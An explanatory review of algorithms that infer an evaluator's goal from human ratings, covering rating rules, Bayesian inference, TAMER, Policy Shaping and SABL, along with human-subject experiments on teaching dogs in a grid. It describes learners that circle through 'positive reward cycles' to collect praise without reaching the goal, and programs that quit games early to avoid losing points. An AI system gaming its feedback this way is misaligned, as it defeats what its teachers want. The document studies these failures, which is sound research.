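# Inferring an evaluator's goal from ratings: what algorithms assume about how people judge

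## The setting: an evaluator, a learner and an unknown goal

In learning from evaluative feedback, a person, the evaluator, teaches a computer program, the learner, by rating its behaviour. Each rating may be "good" or "bad", a number, or a class on a scale. The learner treats the ratings as evidence of the evaluator's goal, estimates that goal, and then acts to achieve it. The field grew out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by acting and collecting numerical rewards, and keeps most of its vocabulary.

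In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the rewards in advance, which is hard to do well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists programs that pursued intermediate rewards without reaching the real objective, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points. People cannot always demonstrate a task for the program, but they may still be able to rate its attempts. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) compares this to sports coaching, where the coach usually cannot perform at the athlete's level but still gives useful feedback.

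Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a household robot that arrives in a new home with general training and has to learn where its owners keep things and which habits annoy them. Nobody has a formula for these preferences, and they add that one may not exist where judgements are subjective and inconsistent, as in matters of taste. Most algorithms that learn from ratings still assume that a stable goal exists.

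Ratings take little effort to give, but an evaluator who says "good" can mean several things. To infer her goal, the learner has to assume how she turns what she sees into a rating. That assumption is the rating rule, and every conclusion the learner draws about the goal depends on it.

### A robot at a fork

A robot must choose one of three corridors, A, B or C. The evaluator wants it to go to either the kitchen or the laboratory, but the robot does not know which. Reaching the kitchen takes 2 steps through A, 4 through B and 6 through C. Reaching the laboratory takes 6 steps through A, 4 through B and 2 through C. Once the robot has entered a corridor, it has no further choices. It takes B, and the evaluator says "good".

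In the standard vocabulary, a *state* is the situation the learner is in, such as standing at the fork. An *action* is something it can do there, such as entering B. A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the probability that the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$. A *reward function*, $R(s,a)$, assigns a number to each action in each state. If the evaluator wants the robot to arrive quickly, the reward can be −1 for every step until it arrives.

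The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a stretch of behaviour:

$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The corridors are short, so $\gamma = 1$ here, and the route through B to the kitchen has a return of −4.

Return describes a stretch of behaviour that has already happened. Two further functions describe what the learner can expect. The *value* of a state is the average return from that state onward if the learner follows policy $\pi$:

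$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

The *action value* is the average return if the learner first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ after that:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big].$$

A star in place of $\pi$ marks the best possible policy. With the kitchen as the goal, $Q^*(\text{fork}, A) = -2$, $Q^*(\text{fork}, B) = -4$ and $Q^*(\text{fork}, C) = -6$. The best value the robot can get from the fork is therefore $V^*(\text{fork}) = -2$.

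The *advantage* of an action is how much better or worse it is than what a given policy achieves on average from the same state:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

For a robot that always takes C, $V^\pi(\text{fork})$ is −6 and the advantage of B is $-4 - (-6) = +2$. For a robot that takes C 90% of the time and A 10% of the time, $V^\pi(\text{fork})$ is −5.6 and the advantage of B falls to +1.6. The advantage changes because the robot's usual behavior is different, even though the action and the goal are the same.

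*Regret* is how much value an action loses compared with the best one available:

$$\text{regret}(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a).$$

Regret is zero when the action is optimal, and the regret of a longer stretch is the sum over its actions. The regret of B is $-2 - (-4) = 2$. All of it comes from the first step, because the robot makes its only real choice at the fork. One step into B, the robot has collected a reward of −1, the same as in A or C, but its regret is already 2. Regret is also the negative of the advantage relative to the best policy.

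### Infer the goal, then serve it

Algorithms that learn a goal from ratings share two steps, learning a reward function from people's answers and training a policy on it. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the general pattern as a loop that alternates between the two. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) take on both tasks for ratings in particular in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*.

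Bayes' rule gives the cleanest statement of the inference:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{ratings}) \;\propto\; P(\text{ratings} \mid \text{behaviour}, \text{goal}) \; P(\text{goal}).$$

The last term is the prior, what the learner believed before seeing any ratings. The middle term is the probability that an evaluator with this goal would give these ratings to this behaviour. The learner multiplies the two for every candidate goal and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives its new belief. The goal can be a reward function or a target policy, which is the behaviour the evaluator is trying to teach. A target policy contains less information. If the target policy is "take A", B and C are equally wrong, whereas a reward of −1 per step also ranks B above C.

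Researchers inferred rewards this way before they applied the method to ratings. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir combined prior knowledge with evidence from an expert's actions to obtain a probability distribution over reward functions. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* applies Bayesian inference to trainers' ratings. In its model, the meaning of a rating depends on both the behaviour the trainer is teaching and her teaching strategy.

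To run the calculation the learner needs an actual formula for the middle term. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, supply one for ratings on a scale with $K$ classes. They suppose that the evaluator perceives the return of a stretch of behaviour $\xi$ with some random error, and that she reports the class into which her impression falls:

$$P(\text{rating} = k \mid \xi, \text{goal}) = F(b_k - G) - F(b_{k-1} - G).$$

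Here $G$ is the return of $\xi$ under the candidate goal, $F$ is the S-shaped logistic curve, and $b_{k-1}$ and $b_k$ are the lower and upper borders of class $k$. The borders need not be evenly spaced.

Suppose the scale is "poor", "fair", "good", with borders at −5 and −3, and the robot's initial belief in each room is 0.5. If it had gone down A and heard "good", the rule would give that rating a probability of 0.73 for the kitchen (return −2) and 0.05 for the laboratory (return −6), and the robot's belief in the kitchen would rise to about 0.94. But it went down B, where the return is −4 whichever room she has in mind, so the rule gives "good" a probability of 0.27 either way and the belief stays at 0.5.

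The second step is to choose behaviour that serves the inferred goal, usually by finding the policy with the highest expected return under the learned reward function. A robot that assigns probability 0.94 to the kitchen should choose corridor A, and will need about 2.2 steps on average. At 0.5, each corridor takes 4 steps on average, so the robot has no reason to prefer one. A rating improves the robot's behaviour only if it changes the robot's belief.

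Real problems have far more than two candidate goals, and few algorithms carry out the full calculation. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) notes that exact inference is often intractable, so researchers approximate it or keep only the reward function that makes the observed feedback most probable. Other algorithms, such as the one in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), let each rating adjust the policy directly, without an explicit estimate of the goal. That algorithm still assumes a rating rule, namely that the number the trainer gives behaves like an advantage. Otherwise the adjustment might not lead toward the behaviour she wants.

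### Why the middle term is an assumption

The learner sees behaviour and ratings but never the evaluator's goal, so it cannot count how often she says "good" when she wants the kitchen or when she wants the laboratory. Someone has to supply those probabilities, because the learner cannot estimate them from its data.

Researchers can measure part of the rule if they fix the goal first. In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues describe work by Cui and colleagues, who gave people incentives to care about a known objective and learned how their facial reactions and gestures tracked it. Kaufmann and colleagues also report that estimating how reliably a person chooses the better option requires a calibration task with known rewards, because the choices alone do not reveal it. Calibration helps, but it replaces one assumption with another, which is that the person will judge a new task, whose goal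 the learner does not know, the way she judged the old one.

Published rules differ in important ways. Kharyal and colleagues, like Baur and colleagues, base their rule on return, but their theoretical guarantees assume that evaluators make no errors. Every stretch of behaviour in a higher class then has a strictly higher return than every stretch in a lower one, so a single violation rules out a candidate reward function.

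Jeon and colleagues read a +1 as a choice between the behaviour the evaluator saw, $\xi_R$, and the behaviour she expected:

$$P(+1 \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_R))}{\exp(\beta\, r(\xi_R)) + \exp(\beta\, r(\xi_{\text{expected}}))},$$

where $r$ scores a whole stretch of behaviour and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks the better one. With the kitchen as the goal and $\beta = 1$, an evaluator who expected the robot to take C praises B with probability 0.88. One who expected A praises it with probability 0.12.

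The difference also affects what "behaviour" must include in the middle term. Under a rule based on return, the learner needs only the stretch of behaviour that the evaluator rated. If she judges against expectations formed from the learner's earlier behaviour, the formula must include that behaviour too. Zhang and colleagues sort the algorithms in their survey by this choice: some equate a rating with a reward, others with an action value or an advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues think people's feedback works better as a comment on behaviour than as a reward to accumulate.

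*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the rating rule an algorithm assumes and the one the evaluator uses. Zhang and colleagues reviewed experiments with synthetic ratings and concluded that whether these algorithms converge depends critically on whether the actual feedback matches the assumed kind.

Experiments with synthetic ratings can also hide the problem. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) produced ratings from 1 to 10 by sorting stretches of behaviour into ten equal bins of discounted return, then trained a reward model whose summed rewards had to match those ratings. Apart from added noise, their simulated evaluator does rate by return. They acknowledge that real feedback may contain various biases. Good results in such a test show that the algorithm can use ratings of that kind, but not whether people produce them. Kharyal and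 colleagues collected ratings from human participants on two robotic tasks. Their method beat an earlier rating-based one, although the participants differed substantially from one another. That is encouraging for the method, but a learned policy can improve for many reasons, so the result does not show that the participants were rating return.

### Ratings beside other kinds of feedback

In a rating, the evaluator judges one piece of behaviour by itself. In a comparison, she judges which of two is better. In a demonstration, she produces the behaviour herself as an example for the learner to follow. In a correction, she changes what the learner did into something better.

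At the fork, a comparison would be "A rather than B", a demonstration would be the evaluator walking through A, and a correction would be steering the robot out of B and into A. All three point fairly clearly to the kitchen. A is better than B on return, regret and advantage if the goal is the kitchen, and worse on all three if it is the laboratory. A comparison also includes its own reference point. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a judgement of a single instance lacks this grounding and usually depends on an implicit baseline, which leaves the person responsible for staying consistent.

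Evaluators can still use different standards when they compare behaviours. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) show two clips from a task in which every step gives a reward of −1. Both clips last two steps, so both have a return of −2, but one contains only optimal moves and the other only suboptimal ones. An evaluator who judges by return has no preference between the clips, while one who judges by regret tends to prefer the clip with the optimal moves.

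Ratings also let a person say that both options are bad. In a comparison, the most she can do is call them a tie, as Kharyal and colleagues point out. However, a learner that uses ratings has to work out what "bad" is relative to.

### What corridor B is worth

Suppose the evaluator does want the robot in the kitchen. Here is B's score under each standard an algorithm might assume she uses.

| Yardstick | Score of B | How the score comes about |
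|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | wrong | A is the correct corridor |
| First-step reward | −1 | every corridor costs 1 for the first step |
| Return | −4 | four steps at −1 each |
| Regret | 2 | B takes two steps more than A |
| Improvement on a learner that usually takes C | +2 | four steps in place of six |
| Improvement on a learner that usually takes A | −2 | four steps in place of two |

The improvement scores are advantages, and they are exact if the learner always takes its usual corridor. MacGlashan and colleagues derive the general form of the same reversal, in which a middling action's advantage is positive while the learner keeps choosing the worst action and becomes negative once the learner has settled on the best.

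An evaluator who marks actions right or wrong would have said "good" only by mistake. An evaluator who judges by return might have said it if she considers −4 good enough. An evaluator who rates improvement would be expected to say "good" to a robot that has been taking C.

B is also the wrong corridor for the laboratory, with the same first-step reward (−1), return (−4) and regret (2) as for the kitchen. If the evaluator used any of those measures, the robot can't infer from her "good" which room she wants. Only the improvement scores change: B is now two steps worse than C and two steps better than A. So if she was scoring improvement, a robot that usually takes C should conclude that she wants it in the kitchen, and one that usually takes A should conclude that she wants it in the laboratory. The robot knows which corridor it usually takes, but it doesn't know which measure she used.

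## Ratings as rewards to collect or as messages about a goal

The robot at the fork treated "good" as evidence of what its evaluator wanted. A simpler design feeds a person's "good" and "bad" straight into reinforcement learning as rewards of +1 and −1. The learner then needs neither a rating rule nor Bayes' rule, and it looks for the behaviour that collects the most praise.

That shortcut still assumes that the evaluator wants the behaviour with the largest total of ratings. Most people do not rate that way, and a learner that assumes they do can end up walking in circles to collect ratings.

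### The two readings

In 2019 Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, wrote both readings down as formulas. A *reward-maximising* learner adds ratings up. If $f_t$ is the rating at step $t$, a number between −1 and +1, then the worth of an action is its own rating plus the best discounted total that the learner can collect afterwards:

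$$Q(s_t,a_t) = f_t + \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\gamma f_{t+1} + \gamma^2 f_{t+2} + \dots\big].$$

The learner takes the action with the highest $Q$. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with the evaluator's ratings in place of the reward function.

A *signal-reading* learner (their term is "action-signaling") uses Bayes' rule, as the robot at the fork did, to infer which target policy $\pi_T$ the evaluator is teaching:

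$$P(\pi_T \mid h_t) \;\propto\; P(\pi_T)\prod_{i=0}^{t} P(f_i \mid s_i, a_i, \pi_T).$$

Here $h_t$ is the history of states, actions and ratings so far, and the term inside the product is the rating rule. In the rule's simplest version, the evaluator praises actions that match the target policy and punishes those that don't. For each available action, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the target policies that prescribe it, then takes the action with the highest total.

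Suppose an evaluator praises correct moves 90% of the time and wrong ones 10% of the time, and the learner can go up or right. One "good" for going up raises the learner's belief that up is correct from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second raises it to about 0.99. A thousand more would barely change that belief. A learner that maximises reward, however, values the thousandth "good" as much as the first, apart from discounting.

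These readings lead to the same choice at the fork, so no experiment there could distinguish them. The robot chooses only once, and the corridor with the best rating is also the one that the ratings mark as correct. The readings also lead to the same behavior if $\gamma = 0$, because the learner then ignores later ratings. They lead to different behavior when the learner makes several choices in a row, gives weight to later ratings, and can return to where it started.

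*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives an everyday reason to expect people to treat praise as a message. A mentor praises a student for writing short, clear sentences. After the student graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, but the student keeps writing that way. If the praise had been only a reward to collect, he should have stopped when the praise did. The paper takes praise to be information about an action's long-run value and not just its correctness. This is a slightly different kind of message, so the term covers a family of rating rules.

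### How praise makes a loop

In 2015 Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, designed a task in which the two readings lead to different behaviour. A dog starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. Its owner wants it to reach the house in the top right corner by going up the left side and then along the top. The other four tiles are garden. An owner who wants to mark moves as right or wrong will praise each step along the path towards the house, scold each step into or through the garden, and praise the dog for coming out again. Suppose the dog makes this round trip:

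| Move | Where it leads | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Up | path | +1 |
| Up | path | +1 |
| Right | path, next to the house | +1 |
| Down | garden | −1 |
| Down | garden | −1 |
| Left | back to the start of the path | +1 |

One lap earns a net +2 and leaves the dog where it began. A sequence that returns to its starting point with a positive total is called a *positive reward cycle*. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going straight to the house is worth 3.44 and circling forever is worth 4.09, so a reward-maximising dog never goes in, even though its owner has rated every move correctly. A dog that reads the same ratings as signals learns the path, because another lap only gives it the same information again, that up is right at the start and down is wrong beside the house.

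The owner could break the cycle by praising the dog only when it reaches the house, or by scolding it so harshly that the penalty for two steps in the garden outweighs the praise for four on the path. But if she praises it only at the house, a dog that reads praise as a signal learns little about the earlier steps. Ho and colleagues argued in 2017 that in longer tasks, teaching the behaviour and blocking every loop takes an unreasonably large number of ratings.

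The loop therefore tests how people think about ratings. Someone who sees them as rewards for the learner to collect should avoid creating the loop, while someone who is commenting on moves has no reason to avoid it.

### What people do

In the first of two experiments that Ho and colleagues reported in 2015, 39 people recruited online rated 24 isolated moves, covering every direction a dog could walk from every tile. Each move came from a different dog, so no rating could depend on a dog's history. The scale ran from a mild shock through "bad dog", nothing and "good dog" to a few treats, and the researchers coded it from −1 to +1. The sum of each person's ratings for the six moves of the loop was positive for 36 of the 39 people and averaged +1.20.

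When the researchers asked these people, 92% said that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises, which is roughly what the loop offers, to nothing at all. Their answers suggest that most of them did not think dogs live in the moment, in which case the loop would be harmless.

This counts heavily against the reward reading, but it does not establish the simple right-or-wrong rule. The researchers grouped people with similar ratings. One group of 17 praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones, much as that rule predicts. Another 17 rated the dog by where it stepped, praising it for moving onto a path tile even when it was walking away from the house. The other five formed a mixed group, and only one of them rated as if the dog were a reward-maximiser.

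The people who rated places fit neither formula. A reward-maximiser could collect their praise by pacing between two path tiles, which is an even easier loop. A learner that took their praise to mean "that was the correct move" would learn that walking away from the house is correct. Most of them understood the task, since 12 of the 17 mentioned going to the house when they described it beforehand. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have been teaching in stages, starting with "stay on the path", or that they expected a dog to recognise path and garden as two kinds of ground. When Ho and colleagues re-analysed the data in 2019 with a different measure of similarity, they found 15 people who rated moves, 16 who rated places and 8 others. On either count, about two in five evaluators gave ratings that would mislead a learner that interprets each rating as "right" or "wrong".

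To make the task more like teaching than rating single moves by unfamiliar dogs, the second 2015 experiment had 37 people train one dog over eight simulated days. The dog followed a script regardless of its ratings. It did badly on the first two days, improved, was perfect on days six and seven, and walked the loop on day eight. Twenty-four of the 37 people still gave the loop a positive total, and the mean total was +0.67. Ratings for correct steps had fallen as the dog improved, but they were still positive.

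After each day, people also judged the dog's ability. Their judgements had a mean correlation of 0.93 with its true policy, measured by how reliably the script chose the best move. So evaluators keep track of what a learner currently does, and a rating rule may have to include that knowledge. It is less clear how well they see change, because the mean correlation for day-to-day improvement was 0.85 in the 2015 paper but only 0.44 in the 2019 re-analysis.

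The original scale might have confused people by mixing a biscuit, which looks like a reward, with "good dog", which looks like a message. The 2019 paper also tested the two kinds of feedback separately, giving 40 people a scale of purely physical consequences, from shock to biscuit, and another 40 a purely verbal scale. Based on participants' own views of what dogs prefer, 36 people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group created at least one loop.

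The other doubt was that people might stop rewarding the loop once the dog had clearly learned the task. A further 41 people trained a dog that was perfect for seven days before it walked the loop. Their average total was +0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is the weakest result for the message reading. But the dog had seven perfect days only because they were scripted. A real reward-maximiser would probably find the loop while praise was still high and never reach seven perfect days, so the result doesn't show that one would be safe with a patient evaluator.

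### Teaching learners of both kinds

In the third set of experiments in the 2019 paper, people taught programs that learned from their ratings instead of following a script. Each of the three versions had 180 people. The learner was a dog that moved at random a fifth of the time in the first version and a dog that never moved at random in the second. In the third, it was Alex, a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom without stepping on a white carpet.

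Each person taught one of six learners for ten days of at most ten steps each. Four learners were reward-maximisers, of which two learned by trial and error and two planned ahead with a map of the grid. In each pair, one learner began with high expectations of untried moves. The remaining two learners were signal-readers. One treated all 2,592 possible target policies as equally likely, while the other considered only the 398 that would be optimal for some placement of rewards on the tiles.

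The researchers first used simulated teachers to check that all six learners could learn the task. A teacher who punished steps in the garden and steps backward, and gave a high reward only for entering the house from the path, succeeded with every learner. A teacher who praised each correct step succeeded mainly with the signal-readers. A person could therefore have taught the reward-maximisers by rating differently.

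In all three versions, people could teach every kind of learner to stay on the path, but those teaching signal-readers were far better at getting the learner to the end of it. The reward-maximisers tended to stay on the path and collect praise. Even so, their teachers did not cut the praise for intermediate steps any more than the teachers of signal-readers did, and in some comparisons they gave slightly more.

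People had less success teaching the learners that planned with a map than those that learned by trial and error, even though the planners were better at maximising reward. If ratings were rewards, the better maximisers should have been easier to teach. The mismatch between the assumed and the actual rating rule hurt teaching more when the learner was more capable.

### TAMER: take the best-rated action and ignore the future

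A learner can take ratings at face value and still avoid the loop if it ignores later ratings. Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, introduced an algorithm that does so. The name stands for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, give its steps:

1. The learner keeps a predictor $\hat H(s,a)$ of the rating that the trainer would give to action $a$ in state $s$.
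2. At each time step it reads the trainer's rating $h$ of what it has just done.
3. If $h$ is not zero, it computes the error $h - \hat H(s,a)$ and adjusts the predictor to reduce it. If $h$ is zero it changes nothing, because the trainer may not be paying attention.
4. It observes the new state, predicts the rating of every available action, takes the action with the highest prediction, and returns to step 2.

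In their experiments the predictor was a weighted sum of features $\phi$ that describe the state and action, so the adjustment in step 3 was

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w\cdot\phi)\,\phi,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. If actions follow one another too quickly for a person to rate each one, TAMER spreads the rating over several recent actions.

Knox and Stone ignore future ratings on the grounds that the trainer knows where a move leads and takes that into account when she rates it. A learner that also added up later ratings would count those consequences twice.

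On the garden path, a dog trained by TAMER with right-or-wrong ratings would stand next to the house and predict +1 for going in and −1 for stepping into the garden, so it would go in. The loop is worthwhile only if the learner counts the praise it gets after stepping into the garden, and TAMER does not. This amounts to setting $\gamma = 0$ in the reward-maximiser's formula, so that $Q$ is just the predicted rating. TAMER never computes a probability for any goal, but it works as if the evaluator's message were "this action is better here than that one".

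Rating places would still cause problems. If people give the same praise for a step towards the house and a step away from it, the predictor scores both steps equally and the dog has no reason to move forward.

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game it was clearing an average of about 66 lines. One of the autonomous methods in Knox and Stone's comparison needed 120 games to reach 50 lines, while others eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. The ratings made learning fast, but most trainers stopped by the fifth game because they did not think they could teach the program to play better. MacGlashan and colleagues later used a physical robot to compare TAMER with their own algorithm, which treats ratings as advantages.

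Because TAMER is short-sighted, it learns which actions the trainer likes but not what they are for. If someone put a fence across the garden path, a dog trained this way would not know to find another way to the house, and the trainer would have to teach it the detour move by move.

### What happens when the learner looks ahead

A learner that adds up future ratings could in principle work out the detour by itself. Knox and Stone (2012) identified the obstacle in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, named it "positive circuits", and traced it to people's habit of giving more positive ratings than negative ones. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2015) reviewed the ratings of 46 people who had trained TAMER on Tetris or on Mountain Car, a task in which a car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. Of these, 45 had given more praise than criticism,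 including some whose agents played Tetris very badly.

They then froze the rating predictors learned from the 19 Mountain Car trainers and had a reinforcement learner maximise the predicted ratings with different discount factors. At $\gamma = 1$, all 19 predictors led to the worst possible performance, in which the car failed to reach the top within the 400 steps allowed. At $\gamma = 0.99$, 18 of them still led to this result. Yet for every predictor, the total predicted rating per attempt was higher at $\gamma = 1$ than at $\gamma = 0$.

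Those people had been training a short-sighted learner, and they might have rated a far-sighted one differently. To test this, Knox and Stone had 42 people train a simulated robot live to find its way to water through a grid of 30 tiles, with five discount factors from 0 to 1. Success fell steeply as the discount factor rose, and 86.6% of the trainers created positive circuits. Some people seemed to adapt. At discount factors of 0.99 and above, most trainers gave more negative ratings than positive ones, and one trainer of a robot with $\gamma = 0.9$ complained that only the punishment key had any effect. Ho and colleagues saw no such shift, so people's unwillingness to change their ratings may depend on the task or the interface.

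Knox and Stone also found a partial fix. In the earlier experiments, reaching the goal ended the attempt, so the learner received no more ratings. They changed the task so that reaching the goal returned the learner to the start, where it could continue to receive ratings. On the garden path, this would make going home the best loop, because it earns four praises in four moves, while the loop through the garden earns a net two in six. With this change, performance was generally high for every discount factor below 1. An algorithm called VI-TAMER, which adds a planner to TAMER's predictor, learned successfully even at $\gamma = 0.99$. It also performed better when the environment changed, because its trainers had in effect taught it where the goal was.

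The fix works only when correct behaviour earns more praise per step than any loop. It would fail with people who rate places, because pacing up and down the path also earns praise at every step. VI-TAMER's planner recalculated the value of all 30 tiles about 40 times per move, which is impossible in a large task. When Knox and Stone used a planner that mostly updated tiles near the robot, as many practical algorithms do, performance dropped again, apparently because of the same surplus of praise.

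### Small grids, imaginary dogs and earlier successes

A sceptic could object that a task with nine tiles and a cartoon dog is weak evidence for a claim about how people teach. Besides, programmers have successfully used people's ratings as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Treating ratings as rewards has worked, but mostly with learners that barely looked ahead. Knox and Stone reviewed earlier systems and found discount factors of 0.7 for a software agent in an online community, 0.75 for a simulated cook, and 0.9 for some others. Programmers who write the reward function themselves rarely use a discount factor below 0.9. One system used 0.99, but its time steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a rating one second ahead counted for about 13% of an immediate one. On the garden path with right-or-wrong ratings, a discount factor of 0.7 makes going home worth 2.53 and the loop 2.01, so the dog goes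 home. These systems succeeded in a range where treating ratings as rewards and treating them as messages often lead to the same action.

The complaint about small grids is stronger. It does little to support the reward reading, since Knox and Stone found the same circling with other tasks, other instructions and a different way of giving ratings, and Mountain Car is not a grid. But the experiments may exaggerate how often loops would matter elsewhere. The virtual dogs faced no penalties beyond the ratings themselves. If each step had carried a penalty of 0.2 on the rating scale, the average loop, which earned +1.20 over six steps, would have totaled zero. Many real tasks have such penalties, or offer no way back to the start. Ten simulated days may also be too short for a person to notice that a pupil is exploiting her ratings.

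Real dogs and children are good at working for rewards, and people do manage to teach them. Ho and colleagues infer that these learners probably also read ratings as messages, since the teaching recorded in their studies should fail with learners who treat ratings only as rewards. This is plausible, but the studies tested only the teachers. Ho and colleagues also accept that the two readings can mix. Few people would use a biscuit to mean "wrong", for example, and praise can signal that a move was right partly because it is pleasant.

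There is strong evidence that a learner should not add up ratings over a long future, but much weaker evidence for any particular account of what ratings mean. In the 2015 experiment, a learner would have needed one rule for interpreting the ratings of the 17 people who judged moves and another for the 17 who judged places.

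## Judging each action right or wrong, and reading silence

The people who judged the dog's moves one by one roughly followed the simplest rating rule, in which the evaluator checks each action against her target policy. In the full version, she gets this check wrong with a small probability $\varepsilon$. After checking, she either gives her verdict or stays silent.

### Counting the verdicts

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, built a learner on this rule in 2013. It is an ordinary reinforcement learner that collects rewards from its task, but a person can also tell it "right" or "wrong" after any move. Each label agrees with the optimal policy with probability $C$, the person's *consistency*, which is the same thing as $1-\varepsilon$. If $\Delta$ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is optimal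 is

$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}.$$

With $C = 0.8$, one "right" gives a probability of 0.8 and two give 0.94, while one label of each kind leaves it at 0.5. Griffith and colleagues also assume that the person has only one optimal action in mind for each state, so praise for one action counts against the others:

$$\pi_F(s,a) \;\propto\; C^{\Delta_{s,a}}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j\neq a}\Delta_{s,j}}.$$

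The learner multiplies these probabilities by those it has estimated from its own rewards and uses the product to choose an action. Where it has few labels, $\pi_F$ is nearly uniform, so the choice depends mostly on the learner's own experience.

This method doesn't require anyone to choose how many points a "right" is worth. For the rival methods in the comparison, the researchers had to tune that number by hand. The rival that added labels to the task's rewards could get stuck in endless loops in the video game Frogger unless the researchers limited each label's value to one point.

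A program programmed with the right answers supplied all the labels in these tests. When the program labelled every move correctly, the new method beat its three rivals in small versions of both Frogger and Pac-Man. When the program labelled half the moves and was right 80% of the time, the new method still did best in Frogger, but one rival beat it in Pac-Man.

The learner also needs a value for $C$. When the true value was 0.8 but the researchers set it to 0.55, the labels made almost no difference, because each one multiplied the odds by only 1.2 instead of 4. Overstating $C$ sped up learning in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that it can lead to a poor policy when labels are rare. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) estimates $C$ for each trainer, so it doesn't have to be set in advance. A trainer who both praises and criticises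 the same action in the same state must sometimes be wrong, so the mix of her ratings is evidence of her consistency.

In *Policy Shaping*, a move without a label leaves $\Delta$ unchanged. The learner treats the evaluator's silence as if she had not been watching.

### Silence as a third rating

A learner that maximises numbers has no good way to score silence. Loftin, Peng and colleagues point out in *Learning Something from Nothing* that if praise is +1 and punishment is −1, scoring silence as zero could give the learner a reason to carry on, since zero is better than −1, or a reason to try something else, since another action might earn +1. The right reading depends on the evaluator. Many dog trainers give treats for correct behaviour and do nothing about mistakes, so a dog that gets no treat has probably made a mistake. If a trainer only scolds, silence suggests that the dog behaved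 correctly.

*Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning*, or SABL, puts this into the rating rule. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, give the fullest account. They add two parameters. $\mu^+$ is the probability that the evaluator stays silent after an action she judges correct, and $\mu^-$ is the probability that she stays silent after one she judges incorrect. Since she can misjudge, each response has two probabilities, one for actions that match the target policy and one for actions that don't:

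$$P(\text{praise}) = \begin{cases}(1-\varepsilon)(1-\mu^+) & \text{correct action}\\ \varepsilon(1-\mu^+) & \text{wrong action}\end{cases}$$

$$P(\text{punishment}) = \begin{cases}\varepsilon(1-\mu^-) & \text{correct action}\\ (1-\varepsilon)(1-\mu^-) & \text{wrong action}\end{cases}$$

$$P(\text{silence}) = \begin{cases}(1-\varepsilon)\mu^+ + \varepsilon\mu^- & \text{correct action}\\ \varepsilon\mu^+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu^- & \text{wrong action}\end{cases}$$

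With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, praise is nine times as likely after a correct action as after a wrong one, whatever the evaluator's habits, because $1-\mu^+$ cancels out of the ratio. Punishment is nine times as likely after a wrong action for the same reason. Only the evidence from silence depends on her habits:

| Evaluator | $\mu^+$ | $\mu^-$ | Silence after a correct action | Silence after a wrong action | Effect of one silence on the odds |
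|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 4.6 to 1 against the action |
| Punishment-focused | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 4.6 to 1 for the action |
| Balanced | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | none |

SABL begins by treating every action as equally likely to be the correct one in each situation. It takes the action most likely to be correct, observes the response and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the equations above.

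Suppose a dog can go up, down, left or right. It goes left, and the evaluator gives no feedback. If the dog assumes a reward-focused evaluator, its belief that left is correct falls from 0.25 to 0.07 and it tries another direction next time. If it assumes a punishment-focused evaluator, the belief rises to 0.60 and it goes left again.

Now suppose the dog assumes its evaluator is punishment-focused, but she is reward-focused, and left is wrong. When the dog goes left, she will be silent 82% of the time, and each silence will make the dog more confident that left is right. She will punish it 9% of the time and praise it by mistake another 9%. The dog is therefore likely to become certain of whichever direction it tried first.

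### How people use silence

To find out which habits people have, Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to train a cartoon dog to chase rats. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points around the screen's edge, and the dog had to run towards the correct side. The volunteers included university students and members of two online dog-training communities. The researchers called a session reward-focused if the person responded to more than half of the correct actions but fewer than half of the wrong ones, and defined the other habits in the same way.

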